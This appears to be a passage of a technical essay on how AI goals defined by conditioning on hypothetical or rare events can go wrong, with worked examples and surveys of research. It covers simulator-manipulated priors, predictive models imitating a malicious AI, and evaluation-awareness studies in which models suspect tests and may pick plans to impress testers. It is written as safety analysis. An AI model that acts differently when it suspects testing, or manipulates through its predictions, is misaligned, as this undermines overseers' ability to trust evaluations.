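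A designer has to make the same choice if the program simulates a reviewer who might deliberate forever. Suppose the reviewer would give a plan 90 in half of the surviving runs and 20 in the other half, for an average of 55. If the reviewer never finished in the runs that would have scored 20, R2's convention would drop those runs and give an average of 90, while the other convention would count them as zero and give 45. Under R2's convention, a plan can therefore score higher if it confuses a reviewer who would have given it a low score.

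A condition can also have probability zero. If a program observes something false in every run, its average is 0/0, which is undefined. A less obvious case is a loop that tosses a fair coin each round, observes that it landed heads, and ends only on tails. The only run that satisfies every observation is an endless series of heads, which has probability zero, so the average is again undefined.

Jansen and colleagues found another difficulty in programs that leave a choice open. Suppose a program returns 1 half of the time. In the other half, somebody who wants the average output to be as low as possible picks one of two options. Option A returns 2. Option B returns 2.1, but half of its runs fail an observation. Taken alone, A is the lower, because all of B's survivors return 2.1. In the whole program, A gives an average of 1.5, whereas B gives

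(0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2.1) / 0.75 ≈ 1.37

B does better because it discards half the runs that return a high number. Jansen and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no rule can calculate the value of every such program from the values of its parts. A system with a conditional goal also picks among options, so it can't evaluate them one branch at a time either. It needs the number of runs that remain in all the other branches.

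### Keeping every run and weighting it

Rejection ignores information that the program already contains. On a calm day the relay loses the report with probability 0.0001, so there is no need to toss a coin and see. *Likelihood weighting* keeps every run and gives it a weight equal to the probability it assigned to the observation. The output is the weighted average

Σ wₖVₖ / Σ wₖ

where Vₖ is the verdict in run k and wₖ is the weight of that run. Each stormy run of the reservoir program has a weight of 0.01, and each calm run has a weight of 0.0001. Over a million runs, these add up to about 100 and 99, the same as the average numbers of survivors under rejection.

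The two methods agree whenever the observed data are discrete, because a run's weight then equals the chance that rejection would keep it. Jacobs illustrates this with two dice that add up to 8. Rejection throws both dice and keeps 5 of the 36 possible pairs. Weighting throws only the first die and multiplies the weight by the chance that the second brings the total to 8. That chance is 1/6 if the first die shows 2 to 6 and zero if it shows 1. Both methods give a mean of 4 for the first die.

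Weighting and rejection still agree if a fair coin decides whether the program checks the sum at all. Unchecked runs have weight 1 and checked runs have an average weight of 5/36, so unchecked runs make up 36/41 of the total weight. Rejection gives the same proportion because it keeps every unchecked run but, on average, only 5/36 of the checked ones.

For a continuous quantity, the probability of any exact value is zero, so most languages use the density as the weight instead. *Probabilistic Programming with Exact Conditions* (Stein and Staton, 2023) gives a typical case. Our estimate of a quantity follows a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and an instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 5 reads exactly 40. Rejection would discard every run. Weighting each run by the density it gives to a reading of 40 produces the standard answer, a bell curve with mean 42 and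 standard deviation about 4.5.

This practice is very common. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, lists Gen, Pyro, Stan and PyMC as languages that use it, and *Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (2025) supports conditioning only in this form. But a density, unlike a chance of surviving, has units. This does no harm in the instrument example, because every weight is a density for the same instrument and the units cancel when we divide, but in other programs they do not cancel.

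### Answers that change with the units

Suppose a fair coin decides what somebody measures. On heads, they measure a height from a bell curve with mean 1.7 meters and standard deviation 0.1 meters. On tails, they measure a weight from a bell curve with mean 70 kilograms and standard deviation 10 kilograms. The program observes a height of exactly 1.8 meters if the coin landed heads and a weight of exactly 80 kilograms if it landed tails. How likely is heads, given that observation?

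Each measurement is one standard deviation above its mean. The density of the height at 1.8 is 2.42 per meter, and the density of the weight at 80 is 0.0242 per kilogram. Likelihood weighting therefore gives heads a probability of

2.42 / (2.42 + 0.0242) ≈ 0.99

If we rewrite the program in centimeters, the height is 180, the mean is 170 and the standard deviation is 10. The density is then 0.0242 per centimeter, and the probability of heads drops to 0.50, even though the people, the coin and the measurements are the same. The result depends on the programmer's choice of units because the calculation adds a density per unit of length to a density per unit of weight.

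The example simplifies one of Jacobs's, in which a program estimates a person's body mass index after observing either their height or their weight. Jacobs found the same fault in a program that measures only height. The person's height has a mean of 1.7 meters and a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. With probability 1/2, the program observes a height measurement of exactly 2 meters, with an error of 0.1 meters. Otherwise it observes nothing. Jacobs ran the program five times in the language Anglican, with 10,000 samples each time, and got estimates of the mean height between 1.806 and 1.823 meters. When the same program used centimeters, the estimates were between 169.4 and 171.5 centimeters.

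This case has a correct answer, 1.7 meters. The conditioning event is that the coin landed tails, or that it landed heads and the measurement was exactly 2. Its probability is 1/2, so the ratio formula applies. The heads part has probability zero, so all the weight belongs to tails, where the program makes no observation of the height. The density method thus gives a wrong answer even though the event has positive probability.

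Saad gives a simpler case of this kind. A fair coin decides whether a number Z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 or set by a second fair coin toss to 0 or 1. We observe that Z is exactly 1. The uniform distribution has no chance of producing exactly 1, so Z certainly came from the second toss. But density weighting uses a density of 1 for the uniform distribution and a probability of 1/2 for the second toss, so it gives the second toss a probability of only 1/3.

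Jacobs's remaining paradox is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox again, in an ordinary-looking program with no branches. Two sound levels x and y follow bell curves with means 10 and 15 and standard deviations of 5, and we observe that they are equal. The program returns the energy of the sound, which is exp(x). Conditioning on equal levels gives x a mean of 12.5 and an average energy of about 139 million. Two levels are equal exactly when their energies are, so we could also write the whole program in terms of energies. But conditioning on equal energies gives x a mean of 0 and an average energy of about 518.

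One could reply that density weighting is what an observe statement means by definition, and that programmers should avoid programs like these. Jacobs concedes that the reply can't be refuted from within the language, and that people can use such languages in practice despite the paradoxes. But a programmer fitting a model can notice an absurd estimate and rewrite the program, whereas a system that has the program as its goal will act on the estimate.

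### Intervals with stated widths

Jacobs's repair starts by replacing exact values with intervals. The program observes that a height lies within an interval of some width around 1.8 meters, rather than that it is exactly 1.8 meters. The weight is now an actual probability, so it has no units, and rejection semantics applies again. If we switch to centimeters, we must also convert the width, and the probability stays the same.

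To get back to exact observations, we let all the intervals shrink together. Each has a width of c·ε, where ε is a small number without units that the whole program shares. The programmer chooses c, which has the units of the measurement. A very narrow interval has a probability of about its width times the density at its center, so an exact observation multiplies a run's weight by

density × c × ε

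Running the program again and again with smaller values of ε would be slow. Jacobs instead treats ε as a symbol and stores each weight in the form r·ε^n, where r is an ordinary number and n counts the exact observations in that run. A run without any has n = 0. The weights follow these rules:

- To multiply two weights, multiply the numbers and add the powers: (r·ε^n)(s·ε^k) = rs·ε^(n+k).
- To add two weights with the same power, add the numbers: r·ε^n + s·ε^n = (r + s)·ε^n.
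- To add two weights with different powers, keep the one with the lower power and drop the other, which is negligible when ε is tiny.

The weighted average divides one such sum by another, and the powers of ε cancel. Jacobs proves that if the calculation never divides by exactly zero, the result is the limit of the ordinary answers as ε shrinks to zero.

In the program that measures a height on heads and nothing on tails, runs with tails have weight 1, or 1·ε⁰, and runs with heads have a weight containing ε¹. The sum keeps only the runs with tails, so the mean height is 1.7 meters whatever units the program uses. Intervals of finite width show the same trend. The probability of heads is about 0.7% with an interval one centimeter wide and about 0.07% with one a millimeter wide. Each further exact observation multiplies a branch's weight by another factor of ε, so in the limit the branches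 with the fewest exact observations have all the probability.

This could surprise a designer whose goal supposes a detailed observation. For example, the designers of the reservoir system might condition on a rain gauge reading exactly 0.4, but the program makes the comparison only if the gauge works, because a broken gauge has no reading. The gauge has a one-in-a-million chance of being broken, and a working gauge is equally likely to give any reading from 0 to 1. The working branch has a weight of 0.999999·ε, and the broken branch 0.000001. The sum keeps only the broken branch, so the system plans as if the gauge were certainly broken.

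The result is correct for the event the designers wrote, that the gauge either is broken or reads 0.4. If the reading is instead treated as an interval of ordinary width, the result depends on how narrow the interval is. The probability that the gauge is broken is about 1% if the interval covers a ten-thousandth of the scale, and about 99% if it covers a hundred-millionth. Adding decimal places to the supposed reading can therefore reverse the system's conclusion about whether there was a reading.

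The repair leaves the relative widths to the programmer. In the example with a height and a weight, both branches have one exact observation, so the limit keeps both, and the probability of heads depends on the two values of c. It is 0.50 for 1 centimeter and 1 kilogram, 2/3 for 1 centimeter and half a kilogram, and 0.99 for 1 meter and 1 kilogram. Using meters in the original program therefore amounted to treating a meter and a kilogram as equivalent tolerances, although nobody had decided that they were.

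Specifying widths also resolves the paradox of the sound levels. An interval of width ε around a level x corresponds to an interval of width exp(x)·ε around its energy. Both versions of the program return the same average if the programmer converts the width this way. Using a width of ε in both makes them return different averages, because they then describe different events for every positive ε.

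When a real instrument made the measurement, the widths can come from its precision. For example, Jacobs notes that we might take a display of 45.88 to mean that the value lies between 45.875 and 45.885. When there was no real instrument, the designers have to choose the widths.

A more cautious approach is for the language to reject some programs that condition on events of probability zero. SLICE, described in *Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2026), can handle a program if at least one path through it conditions only on events with positive probability. Otherwise, the programmer has to widen the observation to a small interval. The advantage for a conditional goal is that the designers find out about the ambiguity before the system acts.

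### Naming a quantity

In some languages, the programmer has to specify a quantity instead of an interval. *Exact Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Disintegration* (Shan and Ramsey, 2017) automates the disintegrations of the previous section for a language called Hakaru. In its example, x and y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the observation is that y = 2x. The programmer has to write an expression, such as y − 2x, and a value for it, such as 0, because the method does not accept the equation itself as a condition.

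The algorithm rearranges the program so that it first draws the value of the expression, t. Since t = y − 2x, the algorithm can replace y with t + 2x everywhere. The resulting program takes t as input, draws x uniformly, and requires t + 2x to lie between 0 and 1. This requirement has positive probability even though the original equation did not. Setting t to 0 leaves x uniform between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4.

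The programmer could also write the same line as y/x = 2. The algorithm then calls the ratio s and replaces y with s·x, and this change of variable multiplies each run's weight by x. With s = 2, x still lies between 0 and 1/2, but larger values get more weight, and the mean is 1/3. Hakaru therefore treats y − 2x = 0 and y/x = 2 as different conditions, although exactly the same points satisfy both. It gives the same result whether the condition uses the line's slope or its angle, because relabeling the slopes as angles doesn't change the family of lines.

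Hakaru allows only one such observation, at the end of the program, so it avoids the problem of having different observations in different branches. The ambiguity about events of probability zero remains, but anyone reading the program can see which expression the programmer chose.

Stein and Staton make exact conditioning a basic operation, written =:=. The line x =:= 40 makes x equal to 40 in everything that follows, whereas a test checks whether x equals 40 and rejects the run if it doesn't. If x follows a bell curve, the test rejects every run, but exact conditioning returns 40.

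Stein and Staton prove that conditioning two expressions to be equal follows simple laws in two settings, finite sets of outcomes and bell curves combined by linear formulas. Programmers can reorder lines as long as no line uses a value before the program has produced it. After conditioning two expressions to be equal, they can replace one with the other. Stein and Staton apply these laws to a random walk of 100 steps with a few exactly known positions. The original program generates the whole walk and then imposes the known positions. They reorder and substitute to get a program that sets each known position directly and weights the run by the density of the step leading there. Ordinary likelihood weighting can run this version.

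In the bell-curve language, conditioning on an event gives the same answer however the event is written. For example, one can condition on x − y being 0 or on 2x − 2y being 0, because two linear expressions that are zero on the same line differ only by a constant factor. The language avoids the paradox by excluding the expressions that would cause it, such as the ratio x/y, which is not linear. If we added division, conditioning on x − y being 0 and conditioning on x/y being 1 would be different operations, as they are in Hakaru. But few realistic models of a reservoir, let alone of a human reviewer, consist only of bell curves and linear formulas.

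### One record for every run

Saad's October 2026 paper criticizes both density weighting and Jacobs's limits. Density weighting cannot express, for example, the observation that a bell-curve quantity x with mean 0 has a square equal to 4. By symmetry, x should be 2 or −2 with equal probability. But each run fixes the square of x, so it either matches 4 or doesn't, and with probability 1 every run gets a weight of zero. Users often get around this by pretending that the square was measured with a small error, which changes the model.

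Density weighting has a deeper problem when the observed value is fixed in advance. An observe statement multiplies the weight by the density at that value, but probability theory does not determine the density at a single point, because changing it there changes no probability. Saad also shows that a program's text isn't enough to determine what its author meant to observe, since many different observations can produce the same weights. For example, a factor of z could come from observing that an exponential quantity with rate z equals exactly 0, or that a bell-curve quantity with a suitable spread equals its own mean.

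Saad argues against Jacobs by proving that no probability distribution agrees with the shrinking-interval limit for every event. The two gauges from the previous section show why. Given that the gauges agree within any positive tolerance, the probability that they agree exactly is zero, so the limit is also zero. But we were supposing exact agreement, so its probability should be one. If the reviewer gave a plan 100 points when the gauges agreed exactly and none otherwise, the limit would give the plan an expected score of 0, even on the supposition that they agree exactly.

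This objection is weaker than it may seem. Saad notes that if the intervals all concern one fixed quantity, and we ask only for the averages of bounded, continuous functions to converge, then limits do produce a proper conditional distribution for almost every value of the observed quantity. A score that changes smoothly with the gauge readings would therefore avoid this problem, but one that depends on exact agreement would not.

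Saad also objects to observing different quantities in different branches. In Jacobs's program, the event being conditioned on is "a height of 2 meters on heads, or a weight of 90 kilograms on tails". Changing the height to 1 meter gives a different event, but the two overlap, since both include a weight of 90 kilograms on tails. Events that assign different values to a single quantity never overlap, because a quantity can't have two values at once. So no single quantity corresponds to the whole family of events, and the program does not describe an observation in the statistical sense.

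Saad's proposed language therefore removes observe statements from the branches. Every run ends by returning a record, and a single observe statement compares it with the supposed record. A rule then gives each run that matches the record a weight of

prior density / J

where J measures how fast the record changes as the program's random draws change. For y − 2x, J is √5 everywhere, which leaves x uniform and gives the mean of 1/4. For y/x, J is √5/x at each point of the line, so the weight is proportional to x, and the mean is 1/3. The rule thus reproduces Hakaru's answers, and it also covers programs with loops, branches and mixtures of discrete and continuous quantities. If several branches can produce the same record, only those in which the record has the fewest continuous dimensions count.

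In the broken gauge example, a working gauge would return its reading and a broken one would return an empty record. An empty record does not match a reading of 0.4, so the observation rules out the broken branch. But if a faulty gauge could stick at exactly 0.4, that branch would get all the weight, because a working gauge has zero probability of giving exactly that reading.

The rule also removes the widths that Jacobs let programmers choose separately in each branch, but a programmer can still make the same choice in the record. Suppose the coin program returns the height minus 1.8 on heads and the weight minus 80 on tails, and observes 0. The record is legitimate, and Saad's formula gives heads a probability of 0.99 with height in meters and 0.50 with height in centimeters. The meter and centimeter programs observe different quantities, and the formula treats them accordingly.

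According to Saad, no existing language supports this approach in full generality. But the paper proves that a modified version of likelihood weighting converges to the right answer if the record consists of some of the program's own random draws. The modified version takes the runs so far that have positive weight and keeps only the ones with the fewest continuous observations.

Saad's guarantee has the same limitation as the uniqueness theorem for disintegrations. It covers almost every record the program might return, but not a particular record of probability zero that the designers choose in advance.

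## Events that are possible but very unlikely

If designers widen a probability-zero event until its probability is positive, the ratio formula gives exactly one answer. That may not be the answer they wanted, because when an event hardly ever happens in the normal way, abnormal explanations of it become credible.

Armstrong proposed building hypotheticals on random events that an AI can't manipulate, and he allowed these events to be extremely rare. In a 2015 comment, Christiano replied that supposing such a rare event can make *skeptical hypotheses* (unusual explanations such as a fault, a deception or a simulation) believable. This limits how small the event's probability can safely be. He thought it a more serious problem that the goal comes to depend on what people do in extremely improbable situations. He did not object to supposing events that are reasonably likely.

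### How a rival cause takes over

In the dropped-report example, a missing report was evidence of a storm. Suppose the designers remove that link by buying a relay that never fails in bad weather and adding a chip that discards reports at random. They don't want to lose many reports, so they set the chip to discard one in a million. On any given day, there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that an intruder has taken over the relay and is blocking the report.

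If no report arrives, the probability that an intruder is responsible is

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.91

Ignoring the tiny chance that both causes occur on the same day, a system that supposes the loss by updating as if it had learned of it should be 91% confident that there is an intruder. If the chip discarded 1 report in 100, that confidence should be about 0.1%.

Suppose the intruder wants the reservoir emptied and falsifies the raw records, so that the reviewer would score releasing the water at 100 and holding it at 0. Without an intruder, the chance of a storm is 1 in 100, and the expected verdicts are 89.3 for holding and 60.2 for releasing. With the one-in-a-million chip, the expected verdicts are about 8 for holding and 96 for releasing, so the system opens the valves. With the 1-in-100 chip, they are about 89 and 60, so it holds the water. Both choices are correct given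 the system's goal, which is to score well in the world where the report is lost, even though it assigns a very low probability to there being an intruder today.

We can turn this into a rule. Let p be the probability of the designed cause and δ the probability of the rival cause, and suppose we want the rival's share to be at most η. Then

δ / (p + δ) ≤ η, which rearranges to p ≥ δ(1 − η) / η

and for small η the right-hand side is roughly δ/η. To keep our intruder's share below 1%, the chip has to discard at least about 1 report in 1,000. The coin in Christiano's own oversight scheme comes up heads only 0.001% of the time, so a rival as likely as the intruder would account for half of the heads.

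The δ in this rule is the probability that the rival exists *and* produces the event. An intruder who is present one day in 1,000, but blocks the report on only 1% of those days, gives a δ of 1 in 100,000. If there are several possible rivals, δ is the total of their probabilities. The relevant δ is the system's own estimate, which the designers may not know.

It is harder to say how small η should be. In the example, releasing the water becomes better than holding it once the intruder's share passes about 23%. But if two plans do equally well on ordinary days and differ only when there is an intruder, any share above zero is enough to make one better than the other.

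The designers might try to give the system a model of the world in which intrusions are impossible. Christiano warned that "stuff can get weird fast" with such confident models. For example, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the system would have to find some other explanation for a real intrusion.

They could also define the event more narrowly, as the chip discarding the report rather than the report failing to arrive. That excludes an intruder who jams the signal, but not one who has reprogrammed the chip. If the chance of reprogramming is 1 in 10 million, conditioning on the event still gives reprogramming a probability of about 9% with the one-in-a-million chip. Supposing instead that somebody forces the loss would leave the probability of an intruder unchanged.

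### How far two good models can disagree

Even a very accurate model of the world may not settle what conditioning on a rare event means, because two models can make nearly the same predictions about everything that is likely to happen and completely different predictions about a rare event.

Suppose that models P and Q never differ by more than δ in the probability they give to any event. (The largest such difference is called the *total variation distance* between them.) Then their probabilities for any event A, given E, differ by at most

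δ / P(E)

as long as both models give E a positive probability.

To prove this, split E into the part where A happens and the part where it doesn't. Let a be P(A and E) minus Q(A and E), and let b be the same difference for the other part, so that P(E) = Q(E) + a + b. Write q for Q(A | E), which means that Q(A and E) = q·Q(E). Then

P(A | E) − q = [P(A and E) − q·P(E)] / P(E)

= [q·Q(E) + a − q·Q(E) − q·a − q·b] / P(E)

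= [(1 − q)·a − q·b] / P(E)

Both a and b lie between −δ and δ, and the weights 1 − q and q add up to 1, so the expression in the last square bracket also lies between −δ and δ. Dividing by P(E) gives the bound.

If δ is 0.00001 and P(E) is 0.01, the conditional probabilities differ by at most 0.001, so the expected verdict can change by at most a tenth of a point on the reviewer's scale. If P(E) is one in a million, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

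The relay example shows that two nearly identical models can in fact disagree widely after conditioning on a rare event. Let P be a model with no intruders and Q the same model with an intruder on 1 day in 100,000. The distance between them is 0.00001, but given a lost report, the probability of an intruder is 0 under P and 0.91 under Q. The proof also works with the two models swapped, which gives a bound of 0.91 because Q(E) is 0.000011. The actual difference equals this bound, so no better bound of this kind can hold in general.

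More data would help very slowly. At one report a day, the designers would wait about 270 years for an intrusion, and until then both models would fit the records almost equally well. The one-in-a-million chip would discard a report about once in 2,700 years, but a chip that discards 1 report in 100 would do so three or four times a year, so the designers could see what happens.

### What people would do if it happened

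Christiano's second objection would hold even if the system dismissed every skeptical hypothesis. In his example, a button that sets off explosives works 99.9999% of the time, and an AI makes its decisions as if the explosives will never go off. Christiano thought that if the button failed, people would probably panic and turn off the machine anyway. The AI would then be planning for a world full of alarmed people, when its designers had intended it to plan for a calm one.

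The reservoir's reviewer might react similarly. If the chip discards only one report in a million, the reviewer might suspect a break-in when a report is missing and reject every plan until somebody has inspected the dam. The verdict would then be of little use for judging which plan is better.

Armstrong's repair is to hide the rare event behind a more common one. Suppose that a signal to turn on an AI has to pass two gates. The first lets it through 99% of the time, and the second blocks it with a tiny probability ε. The AI's goal refers to a block at the second gate, but people can't tell which gate blocked the signal. If ε is one in a million, the probability that the first gate was responsible is

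0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.9999

or about 1 − 100ε. People who see the signal fail will therefore assume that an ordinary 1% event has happened. Such an event is also likely enough to be worth preparing for, and they can commit themselves beforehand not to simply try again.

This deals with the panic but not with the skeptical hypotheses, because it hides the difference between the two blocks only from people. The system still supposes an event with a probability of one in a million, and an intruder who trips the second gate one day in 100,000 still accounts for 91% of the probability. The method also fails if people can tell the two blocks apart, say from a log file. It doesn't help when the blocked case is itself dangerous, as it would be if a block meant releasing a hostile AI.

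The purpose of the second gate is also unclear. The first gate blocks 1% of signals either way. If the designers can accept that, they could define the goal by a block at the first gate, which would largely answer both of Christiano's objections.

### Short programs and simulated worlds

The intruder's probability was easy to state because we made it up. It is much harder to say what probability a system should give to stranger rival hypotheses, such as that its whole world is a simulation. One formal approach starts from the *Solomonoff prior*, also called the universal prior, which weights every program that could have produced the data by its length, halving the weight for each additional bit. A program's running time doesn't affect its weight.

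Christiano argued in 2016 that the Solomonoff prior might be "malign", and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives a detailed version of the argument. Suppose we use the prior to predict what somebody will type next. One program simulates our universe from the beginning and reads off the typing, but it needs a lot of extra code to find the right person. Another program simulates a simpler universe, where intelligent beings evolve and run simulations of ours. As long as these beings predict the typing correctly, their program keeps its weight. They can then change the prediction at an important moment to influence whoever is relying on it.

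Xu estimates how long the second program would have to be, using the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few simple rules. The rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a method of reading the output might take about 16 bytes, with 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. Specifying that someone is using this prior to make an important decision might take a million bytes. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, describing a universe of schemers could take up only a small part of the total length.

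Supposing a rare event makes such rivals stronger. An event with a probability of one in a million costs an honest program about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A program whose inhabitants deliberately bring the event about pays almost nothing for it. If it started 17 bits behind, it is now 3 bits ahead. (The intruder at the relay is in this position, since odds of 1 in 100,000 amount to about 17 bits.)

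Critics dispute several steps of the argument. A program that predicts correctly for years and then starts to manipulate seems longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu answers that the program doesn't need to specify the change, because the beings inside it decide on it themselves. Simulating other universes might also take more resources than the beings could gain from it, depending on how much computing power their universe allows, which nobody knows. Rival groups of simulators might cancel out each other's influence, unless one of the simplest universes has most of the weight or the groups find a way to share the influence.

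The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic problem in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. No program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate anybody who uses it. They can only study practical approximations. But a practical method would favor programs that run quickly, so it would give little weight to an extremely slow program that has to simulate whole galaxies first. A commenter replies that manipulation doesn't require a complete simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will earn its trust without hiring copies of the other nine.

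In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025), a former skeptic, no longer thinks the argument is obviously flawed. The universal prior doesn't encode the fact that the reasoner is part of the world and runs on a computer, so under this prior, readings from inside a star would be as natural a source of data as readings from a robot. A universe of simulators who care only about decision-makers gives a simple explanation of why the data come from a robot. Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, because the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life early and have vast computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about other universes.

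Wyeth also expects the threat to fade as important moments pass without interference. This is less reassuring for a conditional goal, because supposing a rare event can raise the probability of interference again after uneventful days have lowered it.

The argument may not need the universal prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, David Matolcsi imagines an honest oracle during a crisis with a neighboring alien civilization. People ask it how likely their president is to approve of their decision ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. By any normal calculation, war is more likely to earn approval. But the oracle also considers the possibility that it is in a simulation, which can sway its answer. These questions have the same form as a conditional goal, with the later verdict as V and the hypothetical decision as the supposition. No experiment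 has tested any of these arguments, and it is hard to see how one could. The disagreement is mainly about how much weight a sensible reasoner would give to simulators.

### Predictive models and unlikely text

The same worry takes a more practical form with language models. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) considered a model that only predicts which text would appear in the world, given some text as input. For such a model, a prompt is a conditioning event. To get useful research out of it, we could give it the title of a paper that solves the problem of making AI safe and let it predict the rest.

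A good predictor conditioned on a paper that completely solves AI safety will take into account how the paper could have been produced. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to inferring who played an exceptionally strong game of chess. If the game was played in 1990, the players were probably human, but if it was played in 2022, at least one was almost certainly a computer. Similarly, if the AI safety paper is dated next year, one possible explanation is that a malicious, superintelligent AI wrote it to manipulate its readers. Under that explanation, the predictor would output its best prediction of what that AI would write.

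A safe prompt therefore needs some minimum probability, as in Christiano's first objection. If a malicious AI could fake any observation, then a prompt less likely than the existence of such an AI will tend to produce that AI's output. The relevant probabilities are again the predictor's own. Hubinger and colleagues suggested conditioning on a disaster that sets back AI development, such as a nuclear war, but this backfires if the predictor knows enough about politics to consider the war extremely unlikely.

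Using the predictor's output as its next prompt makes the problem worse, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Three steps with a probability of 1 in 100 each have a combined probability of 1 in a million. Many short, separate runs avoid this, but if each run has an independent probability r of imitating a malicious AI, we should expect the first such imitation after about 1/r runs.

Hubinger and colleagues also considered a design close to the counterfactual oracle, in which people commit to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. The predictor might conclude that somebody has hacked the generator. The people in the predicted world might take the number as evidence that they are in a simulation and start behaving strangely. Both of Christiano's objections therefore apply to this design. The probability the predictor assigns to being in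 a simulation itself sets a second lower limit on how probable the supposed event can usefully be. Hubinger and colleagues saw no way to reduce this limit by choosing better prompts, because anything we suppose could also happen in a simulation.

Hubinger and colleagues drew their evidence from a few informal trials with versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. One version ended an essay on the future of AI by stating that an AI writer had written it. It also tended to judge newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, though it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. These trials show that a model can infer where a text came from, but not that improbable prompts lead it to imitate malicious AIs. Hubinger and colleagues were also unsure whether a model still counts as a predictor after further training on human feedback, which all of today's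 assistants have had.

### Models that suspect a test

For recent models, the most common skeptical hypothesis is that the situation is a test. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it was part of a benchmark. In a random pair of transcripts, one of each kind, the models rated the one from a test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

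The models also raised many false alarms. In a separate comparison, six models judged real coding sessions, and between 41% and 60% of the answers classified the session as a test, depending on whether a Claude, GPT or Gemini model had done the coding. These percentages may be too high, because a question that mentions testing can make a model more likely to classify a session as a test. This affects the 76% to 89% figures less, since they depend only on how the models rank the transcripts. Nobody has checked whether the models answer such questions honestly.

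Models also say, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs on scheming tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions 20% of the time early in training and 80% by the end. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model for misalignment because the model voiced this suspicion so often.

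A model may distinguish tests from ordinary chats internally without mentioning it in its answers. Heidari and colleagues searched six models with downloadable weights for a pattern of activity that separates test prompts from ordinary chats. In every model, the pattern at the best layer ranked a test prompt and a chat correctly more than 70% of the time. Yet when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, three times each, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of suspicion that it was being tested. Artificially shifting the pattern toward its test side made three of the models, two Olmo models and one Qwen model, express suspicion more often. The pattern may partly reflect style, since test questions and casual chats are written quite differently.

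Neither study varied how probable the situation was, so they don't show that improbability alone makes a model suspicious. But they suggest that "this is a test" can start out far more probable than an intruder at the relay. Suppose the reservoir system thinks there is a 10% chance it is in a test, and that test designers, who like unusual situations, stage a lost report in 1 in 100 tests. The rival cause then has a δ of 0.001. With the one-in-a-million chip, the system would be 99.9% sure that a lost report means a test. To bring that probability down to 1%, the chip would have to discard about 1 report in 10. Otherwise, the system will choose the plan it expects to impress the testers and carry it out on a real reservoir.

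## Supposing by changing the world instead of learning about it

The system considers intruders, simulators and suspected tests because it supposes a rare event as if it had learned that the event happened, and it then has to explain why. If it instead supposes that somebody makes the event happen, it already knows the cause. To use this idea in a goal, designers need a model of what causes what, because a probability distribution alone can't distinguish a relay that fails from a relay that somebody unplugs.

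### Structural models and Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard models of this kind. A *structural causal model*, as von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) define it in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, has three parts:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model
- ordinary variables, whose values the model works out
- one equation for each ordinary variable, which computes it from its direct causes and from background variables

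For every setting of the background variables, the equations must have exactly one solution. A probability distribution over the background variables therefore gives a distribution over everything else. For the dropped-report example, the equations are

```
storm   = U1
lost    = f(storm, U2)
verdict = g(plan, storm)
```

where U1 and U2 are the background variables. The *intervention* do(lost = true) deletes the second equation, puts "lost = true" in its place and leaves the other two alone. The weather doesn't depend on the second equation, so the chance of a storm stays at 1 in 100.

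A question about what *would have* happened also has to take account of what did happen. Pearl answers it in three steps:

1. Infer the background conditions, by updating their distribution on the actual observations.
2. Set the variable, by replacing its equation with the supposed value.
3. Recompute everything else from the inferred background and the altered equations.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate the steps with three quantities, X = U, Y = X + V and Z = X + Y + W. The background variables U, V and W are independent, and each follows the standard bell curve. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and ask what Z would have been if Y had been 3. The first step gives U = 1, V = 1 and W = −1. The second replaces the equation for Y with Y = 3. The third leaves X at 1 and gives Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

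The same model gives different answers to two simpler questions about Y = 3:

| How we suppose Y = 3 | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| We learn that Y is 3 and know nothing else | 1.5 on average | 4.5 on average |
| Somebody sets Y to 3 and we know nothing else | 0 on average | 3 on average |
| We saw X = 1, Y = 2, Z = 2 and ask what if Y had been 3 | exactly 1 | exactly 3 |

### What forcing the event achieves

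An intervention doesn't divide by the probability of E, so do(E) makes sense even when that probability is zero. To suppose a loss at exactly three seconds, we replace the equation for the time of the loss with the constant 3. We don't need a family of alternatives or a shrinking interval. The answer is well defined, but it differs from the one we would get by learning of such a loss. The chance of a storm is 1 in 100 under the intervention, instead of about a half.

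Intervention also avoids the inference that there is an intruder. With the one-in-a-million chip, a system that learned of a lost report was 91% confident that someone had taken over the relay. Under do(lost = true), the probability of an intruder stays at 1 in 100,000, and the system holds the water.

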